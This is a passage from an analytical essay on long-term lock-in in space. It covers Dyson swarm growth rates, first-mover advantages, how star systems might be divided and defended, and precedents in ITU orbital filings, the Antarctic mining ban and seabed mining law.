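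Hanson makes a broader case against fixed values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of one of MacAskill's books, he argues that immortality produces neither stable values nor a takeover. Cities, clubs and nations can outlive their members indefinitely, yet their values often change. Software does not age, but it still "rots". As programmers add features, its parts come to depend on one another, until each change costs so much that the owners throw the program away and start again. Legal systems also grow more tangled with time, Hanson notes in *Will World Government Rot?*

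A stored copy does not rot, so this objection applies mainly to the working institution. An AI system that managed the mining robots of 2040 perfectly might be useless for those of 2140. The institution could update the system and risk changing its goals, or it could ban new robots and risk falling behind a rival. A hegemon could ban them without that risk because it would have no rival. Hanson doubts that anyone will become a hegemon because he is skeptical that one AI system could suddenly outgrow all the others. He adds that even a hegemon would probably meet competing aliens in about a billion years, but that would not help anyone living under it before then.

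Hanson has since conceded part of the argument. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he considers a world government run by *futarchy*, his proposal that people choose goals and use betting markets to choose the policies most likely to achieve them. Such a government might be competent enough to preserve itself and block rivals while civilization dwindled. He therefore doubts that governments will become that capable more than he doubts that a capable one could last. He also warns that any central power strong enough to prevent a bad lock-in could cause one.

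In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) questions whether people can influence AI only early on. They might instead have a long period in which to watch how AI systems behave and reward them accordingly. On Mars, that period would last as long as residents, or their suppliers on Earth, could still switch off, retrain or replace the machines that enforced the charter.

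## The race for the Sun's energy and other stars

An AI-enforced constitution could last indefinitely only if no rival could overpower its enforcers. A country or company might become that powerful by building self-copying machines in space. The largest energy source within their reach would be the Sun, and a *Dyson swarm*, a very large number of solar collectors orbiting it, could capture much of its output. Nobody has built a collector from material mined in space, so estimates of how fast a swarm could grow come from calculation alone.

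### Taking Mercury apart

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) contains the best-known calculation. Armstrong and Sandberg wanted to sharpen the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens, by showing how easily a civilization like ours could spread to other galaxies. They assume that people will eventually be able to automate any task, including building new factories, and work out what known physics would allow.

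The reflectors would be made from Mercury, which is close to the Sun and rich in iron. Half of its mass could surround the Sun at Mercury's distance with almost 4 kilograms of material per square meter. That is enough for a sheet of iron half a millimeter thick, and a thin film on a frame would need less.

The work starts with one square kilometer of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power machines that throw rock into space, where other machines turn it into collectors. Those collectors beam power back to the mine. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight becomes usable power, a tenth of this power lifts material, and half of the material is suitable for building collectors. They allow five years to turn each load into working collectors.

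On these assumptions, one square meter of collector lifts about a ton of rock a year, enough for roughly 135 square meters of new collector. The five-year delay greatly slows growth, but the total area still doubles about every eight and a half months. Armstrong and Sandberg find that Mercury would be gone in 31 years. The last load would take another five years to process.

About 98% of the mining would happen in the last four of those 31 years. A swarm would therefore look small for most of its construction, and a government that waited until it looked alarming would have very little time to respond.

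The result depends little on efficiency. If the machines lifted only a tenth as much rock, the doubling time would rise to about 13 months, and the project would take roughly one and a half times as long. It would matter much more if the machines could copy everything except their computer chips, because the swarm could then grow only as fast as someone delivered chips. Armstrong and Sandberg also mention the problem of cooling Mercury's molten core while taking the planet apart. Their calculation makes a fast swarm plausible for a civilization that already has fully self-copying industry, but it gives no reason to expect that industry by any particular date.

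### How much energy is at stake

Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts. The table compares this with sunlight, before any losses in converting it to useful power.

| Source | Watts | Multiple of human energy use |
|---|---|---|
| All human energy use | 2 × 10¹³ | 1 |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | about 9,000 |
| 0.1% of the Sun's output | 3.8 × 10²³ | 19 billion |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 19 trillion |

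Earth receives slightly less than half a billionth of the Sun's output. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, give the share as two-billionths, probably meaning one part in two billion. Capturing 0.1% of the Sun's output would, as they say, raise human energy use more than a billionfold, even if collectors turned only a tenth of it into useful work.

SpaceX's plans are tiny by comparison. One of Elon Musk's share awards sets a goal of 100 terawatts of computing, which is five times as much power as humanity uses now but only about a quarter of a trillionth of the Sun's output. A swarm would have to be billions of times larger to shut rivals out.

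### What a head start is worth

Suppose two rivals build swarms in the same way, but one starts earlier. If the lead is L and the doubling time is T, the leader's swarm will be 2^(L/T) times as large as the follower's. The same lead can therefore be trivial or overwhelming, depending on how fast both swarms grow.

| Doubling time | Ratio with a three-month lead | Ratio with a one-year lead | Leader's final share with a one-year lead |
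|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.04 to 1 | 1.15 to 1 | 53% |
| 1 year | 1.19 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 8.5 months, as Armstrong and Sandberg imply | 1.28 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 1 month | 8 to 1 | 4,096 to 1 | 99.98% |

The last column assumes that the leader and the follower both keep growing until nothing is left to claim. Until then, the ratio only describes their relative size, and a follower who found a better design could still overtake the leader. Once every good orbit and asteroid has an owner, the ratio describes how that property is divided between them.

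Tom Davidson makes a similar argument in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). A country that produced 90% of the world's output because of better technology would normally lose that lead once it ran out of things to invent and others caught up. If it took 90% of the solar system's resources before they caught up, others could copy all its technology and still have only a tenth of the energy. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of those resources. If it could not, settling space would preserve an existing imbalance but not worsen it.

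The leader could also shade the follower's collectors by placing its own closer to the Sun, much as one company's masts on a lunar ridge would shade its neighbor's. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that an industry already in space has the "upper ground", because later arrivals must still escape Earth's gravity. The Outer Space Treaty sets no limit on how much sunlight one operator may collect.

### Would rivals wait?

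One space governance researcher divides the contest into three stages: control of Earth through AI or self-copying machines, control of the Sun's energy, and control of the galaxy. The researcher expects the first stage to settle about 70% of the long-term outcome and the second about 30%, leaving almost nothing to the third. A group that went straight to another star without first competing for the Sun would need far more costly rockets, and whoever controlled the swarm could stop the group from leaving.

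The same researcher thinks that building a swarm from asteroids instead of Mercury could begin between 2035 and 2060 and take 20 to 60 years. In one example, a company starts with $500 million, and a rival that notices four years later has to spend $40 billion to catch up. These are personal guesses, partly based on an unpublished model. At least one figure looks wrong. The researcher says 0.1% of a swarm would provide 700 million times as much energy as Earth. If that means human energy use, the figure would be right only if the collectors wasted about 96% of the sunlight.

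The obvious reply is that rivals would not wait four years, or even one. If industry doubled every month, a country that started a year late would be twelve doublings behind. At the recent pace of economic growth, output doubles about every 30 years, so twelve doublings take about 360 years. No government would knowingly accept such a delay. If it started only a week late, its rival would have about 1.17 times as much industry.

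But rivals might not be able to start when they wanted to. They would have to notice the project, master the same technology and get their machines into space, and whichever took longest would determine the leader's head start. Because SpaceX dominates the launch business, a rival with excellent robots might have to wait for rockets. An operator could also present the early stages as ordinary asteroid mining, although the researcher gives only about a 20% chance that anyone could hide a swarm this way, and even then only briefly.

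### Winning on Earth first

The race for the Sun might never happen if one country came to dominate Earth first. In his essay for Forethought, Davidson argues that a country could do so without a war. With AGI and capable robots, it could turn output into more workers, who would produce still more output, so growth might speed up as the economy got larger.

Suppose two countries that do not trade start with 60% and 40% of world output, and each has a percentage growth rate proportional to the size of its economy. By the time the larger economy has doubled, it has 67% of the total. When it has grown tenfold, it has 86%, and when it has grown a hundredfold, 98%. If both economies instead had the same fixed doubling time, their shares would stay at 60% and 40%.

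Trade weakens this argument, because countries that trade grow together. If the rest of the world formed a single bloc, a country with a quarter of world output could not outgrow it, so the leader would need more than half. Davidson thinks the United States might reach that share through its lead in AI, and notes that the United States and its allies together already have more than half.

He finds the spread of technology a stronger objection. Rivals can copy inventions more cheaply than the leader can make them, and American companies would want to sell their AI services to factories abroad. He therefore thinks a leading country could probably outgrow the world only if it made a determined effort to keep its technology to itself. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* objects that spies and former employees carry secrets at an ordinary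 human pace. If the leader were advancing a hundred times faster than normal, what they stole would soon be out of date. This is convincing for leaks but less so for exports, because foreign manufacturers who used the leader's AI every day would learn much faster than spies.

Davidson also considers a single company with $1 trillion of equipment. If that equipment doubled every month, the company would have $512 trillion after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion of productive capital in the rest of the world. He first estimated a doubling time of about a year just after AGI, which would leave the company with less than $2 trillion after nine months. He later decided that faster doubling was more plausible, because AI might already be well beyond human level by the time such a company started building.

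*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, simulates two competing economies thousands of times, giving one a head start in AGI of 3 to 24 months, to test when an early lead fades and when it grows. The gap tended to close in about 20% of runs, and this share barely changed with the length of the head start. A longer head start mainly made large gaps more common. The leader became at least 100 times richer than its rival within 20 years in 39% to 46% of runs with a three-month lead, and in 58% to 62% with a two-year lead.

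Sytsma had to guess many of the inputs and chose wide ranges for them, so these percentages are not forecasts. In 96% of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap, he had assumed that better AI directly speeds up further AI progress. The model also leaves out space, but it supports the view that what happens after the head start matters more than its exact length. In the model, a follower who acted while the gap was small had a much better chance of avoiding the worst outcomes.

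### Probes to other galaxies

Anyone who controlled a complete swarm could send machines almost everywhere. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine a self-copying machine of just 30 grams, including its AI. After landing on an asteroid, it would build collectors, then factories, and eventually more probes. Most of the launch weight would be fuel for slowing down at the destination.

In the paper's most energy-intensive design, each probe has a fusion rocket, weighs 15 tons at launch and travels at 80% of the speed of light. Sending two probes to each of the 762 million galaxies within reach at that speed would take six hours of the swarm's power, the source of the paper's title. Fission rockets at half the speed of light would need about 30 minutes of that power but reach only 116 million galaxies. A swarm that was 0.1% complete could power the fusion launch in about eight months.

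The six-hour figure assumes a 30-gram machine. With a 500-ton machine, which Armstrong and Sandberg treat as a cautious upper limit, the fusion launch would take 11,400 years. They think the weakest part of the design is their assumptions about rocket efficiency and dust. If space held ten times as many large dust grains as they assume, it would be hard to get probes beyond the nearest few galaxies.

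MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a first mover could set out before others could intercept it, because a follower cannot exceed the speed of light. But a head start protects a probe only for a limited distance, so launching first may not secure everything. With a one-year head start, a probe traveling at 99% of the speed of light is safe from even the fastest possible pursuer for about 99 light-years. At 80%, it is safe for 4 light-years, slightly less than the distance to the nearest star beyond the Sun.

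Between galaxies, speed matters far more than the date of departure. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light-years away, so a probe traveling at 99.9% of the speed of light could leave 22,000 years after one traveling at 99% and still arrive first. The faster probe would need about 24 kilograms of antimatter rocket to stop a 30-gram machine, compared with about 3 kilograms for the slower one. It would also face a greater danger from dust. The first launch would therefore determine who got Andromeda only if later engineers could not build much faster probes, or if the first group stopped them from launching.

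### Three ways to divide the stars

In his essay on persistent path dependence for Forethought, MacAskill argues that the first division of the stars could be permanent because of *defense-dominance*, a condition in which territory is much easier to hold than to take. If every owner could hold off every attacker, star systems would change hands only through sale, gift or inheritance, and owners who did not die could keep theirs indefinitely.

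MacAskill considers three ways to divide the stars. The first is finders-keepers, under which whoever reaches a star owns it. This would preserve the balance of power at the time of the first launches. It would also reward people for leaving before anyone had agreed on rules, since they would lose stars by waiting. With a head start of 4,096 to 1, the leader could take almost every nearby system without breaking any rule.

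An auction would make the race less urgent but preserve the existing distribution of wealth. If AI had left one company with a third of the world's money, that company could buy about a third of the stars. The outcome would also depend on who received the proceeds. If everyone on Earth got an equal share, people who bought no stars would at least be paid for giving them up. If the government running the auction kept the money, it could buy stars for itself.

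A planned allocation could be fairer, but it would preserve the planners' mistakes. The Milky Way has about 250 billion stars, enough to give 30 to each person now alive. Dividing them equally among people on a fixed date would leave out everyone born later and any AI systems that turned out to deserve a share. If each country got an equal share, a citizen of Luxembourg would get thousands of times as much as a citizen of India. If people could sell their shares, many might do so long before anyone knew what a star was worth, as the winners of Prince Edward Island's land lottery did with their lots. Later trade might put the stars to better use, as it gradually corrected farm sizes in Georgia, but the gains would go to whoever held the first titles.

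None of this has a legal basis yet. Haqq-Misra (2023), in *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*, points out that the Outer Space Treaty's ban on national appropriation applies between the stars just as it does on the Moon. A government therefore could not auction a star without a new treaty, and Haqq-Misra thinks history gives little reason to expect new space treaties to succeed. Without one, stars would go by default to whoever reached them first.

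### Would star systems be easy to defend?

The case for permanent ownership depends on defense-dominance, meaning that territory is easier to defend than to attack. Few people have studied this, and MacAskill and Moorhouse say they know of no standard discussion of it. They suggest that distance makes attacks take more resources and leaves neighbors with less to fight over. They also suggest that a defender could surround a star with dust, which would destroy anything arriving at close to the speed of light.

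The researcher Beren Millidge makes a longer case in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, an essay about a universe that advanced civilizations have already filled. He warns that he is not a physicist and could easily be wrong. According to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), invasion fleets are weak because they must carry fuel to brake at their destination, plus more fuel to carry that fuel.

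Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that a fusion rocket that has to stop from 80% of the speed of light must weigh more than 13 tons at launch to deliver 30 grams. The defender has a whole star's energy and all its own factories nearby.

An attacker might be able to wreck a star system without being able to occupy it, because a missile does not have to stop when it arrives. One kilogram moving at 99% of the speed of light carries as much energy as 130 million tons of TNT. On the usual definition, this would still count as defense-dominance, since the attacker takes no territory. But a credible threat of destruction could change who controls a star, because the owner might give up half the system to avoid losing all of it.

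A defender gets more warning of a missile launched from farther away. If someone in Andromeda fired a missile at 99% of the speed of light, the flash of the launch would reach us about 25,000 years before the missile did. At the same speed, a missile from a star 10 light-years away would arrive only 37 days after the flash. A laser would give no warning, but it could hit only targets whose positions the attacker had correctly predicted years in advance. Arguments about war between galaxies therefore mostly don't apply to war between neighboring stars, where the first settlers would live.

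New settlements would be especially weak. A 30-gram machine on an asteroid can't defend anything, and it would need decades to build a full swarm under Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions. If two rivals reached the same star a few years apart, they would compete to outgrow each other there, much as they had around the Sun. The three-stage model predicts that attackers would have the advantage for roughly the first 20 years.

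Even a strong advantage for defenders might not prevent conquest. The same researcher guesses that a developed system could hold off an attacker using five times as much energy, and perhaps 20 times as much. At five to one, a single star would be safe from any other single star, but an owner of a hundred stars could overwhelm it by concentrating the output of six or more. Ownership would be stable only if defenders had a much larger advantage or if no one began with many more stars than their neighbors. Under a finders-keepers rule, some owners probably would begin with many more.

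Attackers could also send information, which travels at the speed of light and needs no fuel to stop. MacAskill expects the first machines at a new star to build radio telescopes to receive further instructions. Anyone who could forge those instructions might take over the system without using weapons. Its owners could ignore all incoming messages, but they would then lose contact with their own side too.

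Defenders would probably have the advantage in a mature system with scattered factories and distant rivals. This is much less certain near the Sun or in the early years of a settlement, when the first owners would be trying to secure their claims. MacAskill notes that castles and trenches favored defenders only until attackers found ways around them. He thinks advanced technology could end this pattern, but nobody can yet show that it would.

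### Distance and independence

Some scholars expect distance to have the opposite effect, producing many different societies that nobody can control. Under the Outer Space Treaty, a colony at another star would on paper remain under the law of the country that launched it, but Haqq-Misra doubts that governments could continuously supervise even a private settlement on Mars. A government 10 light-years from its colony would wait 20 years for an answer to any order.

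Others expect independence to bring war. In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that settling the solar system would create rival worlds able to move asteroids, which they could also use as terrible weapons. The philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2018 that settlers would diverge in culture and biology until they no longer understood or trusted one another. They would also be too far apart for a common government to keep the peace, so each settlement might have reason to strike first.

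These arguments are strong against an empire ruled from Earth but weaker against lock-in, because people can settle many worlds in the same way without ruling them. European colonies changed partly because settlers had their own interests and raised children who had never seen the founding country. An AI that preserved its original instructions would have neither source of change. If one sender put identical copies of it on a million probes, the distance between the copies would make it harder for anyone to persuade them to change.

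Armstrong and Sandberg give another reason to expect uniformity. In older accounts, each colony founds the next, so small changes add up over thousands of generations. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, nearly every probe leaves from the same place, and machines could reach almost every star in two or three generations, so there would be far fewer opportunities to drift.

They also describe how a government could try to prevent diversity. If it feared that dissidents would escape to distant galaxies, it could send "police probes" to get there first. The probes could wait unobtrusively and stop anyone else from building, without settling anything themselves, perhaps indefinitely if they had enough backups. A government could thus close off most of the reachable universe even if it did not want to use any of it.

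Whether distance leads to diversity therefore depends mostly on who launches the probes and what they carry. A thousand groups with different aims would probably produce a varied galaxy, while one group with faithful AI probably would not. Diversity can also be hard to reverse. A guest on the 80,000 Hours podcast suggested that humans might want to agree on some rules for all their descendants before they scatter. For example, if a thousand groups left without agreeing to ban torture, they might never be able to agree on a ban afterward.

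### Selection for the fastest settlers

Robin Hanson expects competition to shape the settlers, whatever their founders intended. In an older paper, *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, he argues that if colonies keep founding new colonies, those that spread fastest will claim the most territory and pass on their tendency to spread quickly. After enough rounds, the settlers at the frontier would care only about moving on. They would burn whatever resources helped them travel faster and leave little of use behind.

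Armstrong and Sandberg reply that this kind of evolution needs many generations. If machines reach every star in two or three, fast settlers have little time to outcompete slow, careful ones. This is a good answer if one group launches all the probes. But if many groups compete, selection can work even in a single generation, because the groups that leave early and travel fast will get more stars than those that wait to think. A group that cared only about expansion could also devote more of its swarm to launches. Hanson's settlers could then take over by winning the first race, without evolving.

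In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls the general danger an "evolutionary future", in which competition pushes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His example is agriculture, which spread because of competitive pressure and not because anyone decided that humanity should farm. He thinks a world government, strong cooperation among many countries, or a strong advantage for defenders could each in principle prevent such a future.

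The third of these would help only those who already had something to defend. If star systems were easy to hold, careful settlers could keep theirs without copying their more aggressive neighbors. But this would also protect whatever the fastest settlers had already taken, and the prospect of keeping it forever would give everyone more reason to hurry. Governments would have to cooperate before the first launches to slow the race itself.

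## Orbital slots, Antarctica and the deep seabed: shared domains with revision built in

Governments have already agreed on rules for Earth orbit, Antarctica and the deep seabed, which lie outside any country's accepted borders. In each case, negotiators provided for changing the rules later. Members of the satellite regime revise it every few years. The countries that run Antarctica took about three years to replace a plan to regulate mining there with a ban. For the seabed, negotiators planned a *review conference*, where members would reconsider the treaty's terms, but governments scrapped the conference before it met.

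### Filing first

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency with 194 member states, administers the Radio Regulations, the treaty on radio frequencies and the orbits from which satellites use them. A company must apply through its government, which files a description of the planned network. The government must then negotiate with governments that filed earlier and whose networks the new one might disturb, a step called *coordination*. The operator has seven years from the filing to start using the frequencies. If it does, the ITU enters the network in a master register, and operators of later networks must protect it from interference.

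The order of filing therefore decides who has to adapt to whom, so an early filing is valuable even to a country with no satellites. In the late 1980s Tonga filed for 16 orbital positions, kept six after established operators objected, and set about leasing them to foreign companies. Networks that exist only in such filings are known as "paper satellites". Oberst (2002) wrote in *Equitable Access To Space* that the ITU's procedures had failed to keep up with the large number of them.

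In principle an early filer's advantage is temporary, because ITU members resolved in 1979 that registering a network should give no country permanent priority. But an operator can keep its position by replacing an old satellite with a new one, much as a company could hold a lunar ridge by replacing its robots' parts. The ITU has no police and cannot fine anyone. Countries comply mainly because interference tends to hurt both sides.

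### The Bogotá Declaration and the reserved slots

The scarcest positions are in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometers above the equator, where a satellite circles the Earth once a day and so stays above the same spot. *The Bogotá Declaration and the Curious Case of Geostationary Orbit* explains that satellites there must stay several degrees apart to avoid interference. At a spacing of three degrees, only 120 could use the same frequencies.

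In 1976, equatorial countries including Colombia, Ecuador, Indonesia and Kenya met in Bogotá and claimed the segments of the geostationary orbit above their territory. The *Declaration of the First Meeting of Equatorial Countries*, reproduced by JAXA, treats the orbit as a natural resource. The countries argued that the orbit exists because of Earth's gravity, so it is not part of outer space and the Outer Space Treaty does not apply to it. Foreign satellites could pass through their segments, but stationing one there would require permission.

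The physical argument is weak, since Earth's gravity also holds the Moon in its orbit. The complaint about fairness was stronger, because countries that could launch satellites were filling the orbit and would leave no room for those that came later. Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements* reports that the declaration was described as a counterweight to "de facto appropriation by states with advanced technology".

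ITU conferences debated the claims in the 1980s, but Oberst writes that few took them seriously. Colombia has never dropped its claim, and its 1991 constitution lists a segment of the geostationary orbit as part of the country. When Colombia raised the matter again at an ITU conference in 2015, the United States, Japan, Germany and 14 other countries replied in the ITU record that they could not recognize such claims.

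The equatorial countries did not win recognition of their sovereignty claims, but they got part of what they wanted on access. At conferences in 1985 and 1988, ITU members set aside certain frequencies and gave every member country at least one geostationary position from which to serve its own territory. A country keeps its reservation even if it takes decades to launch a satellite. In most other frequencies, priority still went to whoever filed first.

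Reserved capacity can lose value while it sits unused. Earlier plans had reserved positions for television satellites. By 2019, other networks had degraded some of these positions so badly that the ITU gave the affected countries, mostly developing ones, a special chance to file for replacements. A country also needs a satellite to use its position, and many have never used theirs.

### Deadlines for large constellations

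Companies then began planning fleets of thousands of satellites in low orbits. The rules suited these fleets badly. Zhang explains in *A Milestone Approach for NGSO Systems* that a single working satellite was enough to bring a whole constellation's filing into use. An operator could therefore launch one satellite and hold a place in the queue for thousands. In 2021 Rwanda filed for more than 300,000 satellites.

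The 2019 conference responded with deployment deadlines for the main frequencies these fleets use. According to ITU's *Non geostationary satellite systems*, an operator must launch 10% of its constellation within two years after the original seven-year period ends, half within five years and all of it within seven. If a government files for 10,000 satellites, its operator needs one working satellite by year 7, 1,000 by year 9, 5,000 by year 12 and all 10,000 by year 14. If it has only 300 in orbit at year 9, the filing shrinks to 3,000.

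The operator's rights shrink automatically to match what it has built, so no official has to accuse it of hoarding. Prince Edward Island's settlement conditions were hard to enforce because they required such accusations. But the deadlines don't help a latecomer if the first operator launches everything, and they may even encourage it to launch faster.

The next conference is due in 2027, and its agenda includes frequencies for use on the Moon's surface and between the surface and lunar orbit. In November 2026 the ITU's top governing conference, attended by 179 countries, adopted its first resolution on lunar exploration, according to Arete News' *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (2026). *ITU Calls for Spectrum Work to Support Lunar Missions* (Jewett, 2026) reports that the resolution strengthens the agency's role in radio communications around the Moon.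 The members could therefore settle who may transmit where before most lunar operators arrive. They have already made one lunar rule in advance. The Radio Regulations have protected the far side of the Moon for radio astronomy since 1979, although nobody has yet built an observatory there.

Delegates will find it harder to change rules that protect existing users. Since the late 1990s, limits on the power of low-orbit satellites have protected geostationary ones from interference. In 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) voted 3–0 to replace these limits in its own rules, according to The Journal of Space Commerce's *Satellite Spectrum Sharing Rules Updated to Enable Faster Space-Based Broadband*. But de Selding (2026) reported in June that European regulators seem willing to leave the international limits alone for now. Evidently, a rule can last through 25 years of regular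 conferences if enough members still benefit from it.

### A million data centers

On January 30, 2026, SpaceX applied to the FCC, which licenses commercial American satellites, to launch up to a million satellites as AI data centers, more than 60 times the number of satellites active in May. The company asked to be exempt from the FCC's deployment deadlines and the bond that operators post in case they miss them, according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026).

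Rivals objected that the fleet would crowd them out. Amazon warned of a "wall of satellites", and Blue Origin asked the FCC to state on SpaceX's license that it conveyed no right to particular orbits. SpaceX called this a truism in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) and complained that Blue Origin wanted the statement only on SpaceX's license. It said it had never claimed exclusive orbits or priority over later systems, and calculated that its satellites would occupy 0.005% of the space between 500 and 2,000 kilometers up.

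That percentage makes the orbits seem more plentiful than they are, because orbits with nearly constant sunlight are a small part of that space. A satellite in a *dawn-dusk* orbit follows the line between day and night and is almost never in shadow. SpaceX's sample layout puts about half a million satellites in sun-synchronous orbits, the family that includes dawn-dusk orbits. At each of 22 altitudes between 707 and 744 kilometers, it has a single ring of 11,131 satellites, or one every four kilometers. *To ODC or not to ODC* (Shi and Christensen, 2026) lists four other projects, two of them Chinese, that would use dawn-dusk orbits at overlapping altitudes.

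The FCC approved SpaceX's application on November 25. Smith (2026) reports in *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* that the company must have one satellite in orbit by November 2033, 10% of the fleet by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. The ITU uses the same intervals. When SpaceX applied, the FCC's own rules required half of a constellation to be in orbit within six years and all of it within nine, so the FCC gave the company more time but did not exempt it from deployment deadlines.

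The license's radio terms are favorable to later operators. SpaceX may use its frequencies only for backup and emergency control, cannot demand protection from interference, and must coordinate with future operators as well as existing ones, according to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX's Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*. The license expires 15 years after the first satellite starts working.

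But the satellites will communicate mainly by laser, which the Radio Regulations do not cover, and the scarce resource is orbital space. Shi and Christensen warn that the ITU and FCC processes focus on spectrum and may not deal adequately with physical crowding. They also point out that safety standards for single satellites allow many failures in total at this scale. If SpaceX safely disposed of 99% of a million satellites, 10,000 dead ones would remain. In the highest orbits the license allows, at about 1,000 kilometers, a dead satellite can stay in orbit for centuries, long after the license has expired.

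The ITU has been revising the rules for radio for a century, but nobody has an equivalent process for deciding how many satellites one operator may put in the orbits that get the most sunlight.

### Antarctica's frozen claims

Seven countries claim parts of Antarctica: Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom. Three of the claims overlap, and most other countries recognize none of them. In 1959 the seven claimants and five other countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Antarctic Treaty, which reserves the continent for peaceful purposes and keeps it open to scientists from any country.

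The negotiators of the Antarctic Treaty could not settle the territorial claims, so they froze them. Under Article IV, no claimant gives anything up, and no country may make a new claim or enlarge an old one. Nothing a country does while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken anyone's claim. A government that has run a base for 60 years therefore has no better legal case than when the base opened. This removes one of the main reasons for rushing to occupy land, though governments can still choose the most convenient sites.

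Twenty-nine *consultative parties* make decisions by consensus. They are the original twelve plus countries that earned a vote by doing substantial research in Antarctica. Since 1991, 30 years after the treaty took effect, any consultative party has been able to call a review conference, where a majority can approve amendments. Every consultative party must still ratify an amendment, but if it has not taken effect within two years, any country can give notice and leave. No party has ever called a review conference.

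The Antarctic Treaty's members made their biggest change, a ban on mining, without using the treaty's review conference. In 1988, after six years of talks, they agreed on a minerals convention that would have allowed mining in any area a commission opened by consensus. The convention could not take effect unless the countries that claimed territory ratified it. In 1989 Australia's prime minister, Bob Hawke, refused to do so against the advice of officials, according to The Strategist's *The Madrid Protocol at 25*. France joined Australia, and the two persuaded the other members to negotiate a ban. Two oil spills early that year, one off Antarctica and the other from the Exxon Valdez in Alaska, helped their case.

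The result was the Madrid Protocol of 1991, which took effect in 1998. Article 7 prohibits "any activity relating to mineral resources, other than scientific research". The need for consensus usually slows change, but here it let two governments block a permissive rule and hold out for a stricter one. The timing may have helped too, because everyone knew that any consultative party could soon demand a review of the whole treaty.

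#### What happens in 2048

Neither the Antarctic Treaty nor its mining ban expires in 2048, though news reports often say that the ban, or even the treaty, does. The Conversation's *In 30 years the Antarctic Treaty becomes modifiable* is more accurate but still misleading, since the members have always been able to modify the treaty if they all agree.

The change on January 14, 2048, is that a single consultative party will be able to force a conference to review the protocol. Lifting the ban would then take several more steps:

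- A majority of the parties would have to vote for it, including three-quarters of the 26 countries that were consultative parties in 1991.
- Three-quarters of the current consultative parties would have to ratify the change, including all 26.
- A binding system for deciding whether and how to allow mining would have to be in force first.

Any one of the 26 could therefore keep the ban in place. In 1991 the United States, under George H. W. Bush, insisted on a way to withdraw. If a conference voted to lift the ban and the change had not taken effect three years later, any party could withdraw with two years' notice. A party could leave this way in about 2053 at the earliest, and only if at least 20 of the 26 had voted to lift the ban.

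In 2016 the consultative parties unanimously declared a "firm commitment" to keeping the mining ban, partly in response to inaccurate reports, according to Maritime Professional's *ATCM Reaffirm Commitment to Ban on Mining in Antarctic* (2016). They reaffirmed it at Helsinki in 2023, but Daily Maverick points out that the Helsinki declaration is not binding and that the ban is not immune to pressure. The exemption for research may be a weak spot, because a geological survey done for research looks much like one done to find oil.

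Governments have also given up little by not mining Antarctica. The ice averages about two kilometers thick, and oil and metal are easier to get elsewhere. People do make money from krill and toothfish in the surrounding ocean, and the members have been less willing to accept limits there. Proposals for new protected areas have stalled because some countries firmly oppose them, according to ASOC's *The Antarctic Treaty*. The mining ban is good evidence that governments can give up something they do not yet want, but it is little evidence of how they would treat a lunar ice field that someone was ready to mine.

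### The seabed and its lost review conference

The floor of the deep Pacific holds potato-sized nodules that contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. In the 1960s and 1970s, many people expected mining them to be very profitable. Developing countries feared that the few states able to mine the nodules would take them all, and they won strong rules in the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The convention declares the seabed beyond national jurisdiction the common heritage of mankind and puts mining there under an International Seabed Authority (ISA).

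A company applying for a deep-seabed mining site had to identify enough seabed for two mines and divide it into two parts of equal estimated value. The International Seabed Authority (ISA) would then choose one part to keep for developing countries or for its own mining company, the Enterprise. Because the ISA chose, the applicant had a reason to divide the area fairly. Under the 1982 terms, miners also had to sell their technology to the Enterprise on fair commercial terms, and the ISA could limit production to protect countries that mined the same metals on land.

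Article 155 provided for a review conference 15 years after commercial mining began. The conference would check whether the system had worked fairly and prevented monopolies. It would first seek a consensus, but if it had not reached one after five years, it could adopt changes by a three-quarters majority. The changes would bind all member states once three-quarters had ratified them.

President Ronald Reagan refused to sign the convention in 1982, and most industrial countries stayed out. They objected to the technology rules, the production limits, the cost of the Enterprise, and the prospect of a majority rewriting their companies' terms after those companies had invested. Several passed their own seabed mining laws.

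The convention received its 60th ratification in November 1993, which meant it would take effect a year later with almost no industrial members to pay for it. Governments therefore rewrote the mining rules before they took effect, and the General Assembly adopted the new agreement in July 1994 by 121 votes to none. The agreement dropped the production limits and the technology rules, freed members from having to finance the Enterprise, and let groups of countries with major interests block decisions in the ISA's 36-member council.

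The agreement also abolished the review conference. The ISA may now review the system at any time, but an amendment to the mining rules has to start with consensus in the council. Under the old procedure, a large majority could have gone ahead without that consensus. The agreement also promised a council seat to the country that had the largest economy in November 1994, which was the United States. If the United States ever joins, it will have that seat even if China's economy is much larger by then.

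Most industrial countries joined after these concessions. The United States signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate never approved it.

### Mining outside the system

More than thirty years later, nobody has mined the international seabed commercially, so the countdown to the original review conference would not have begun. The ISA has issued about 30 exploration contracts but has no rules for mining itself. Its council met for two weeks in July 2026 and delayed the rules again, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*.

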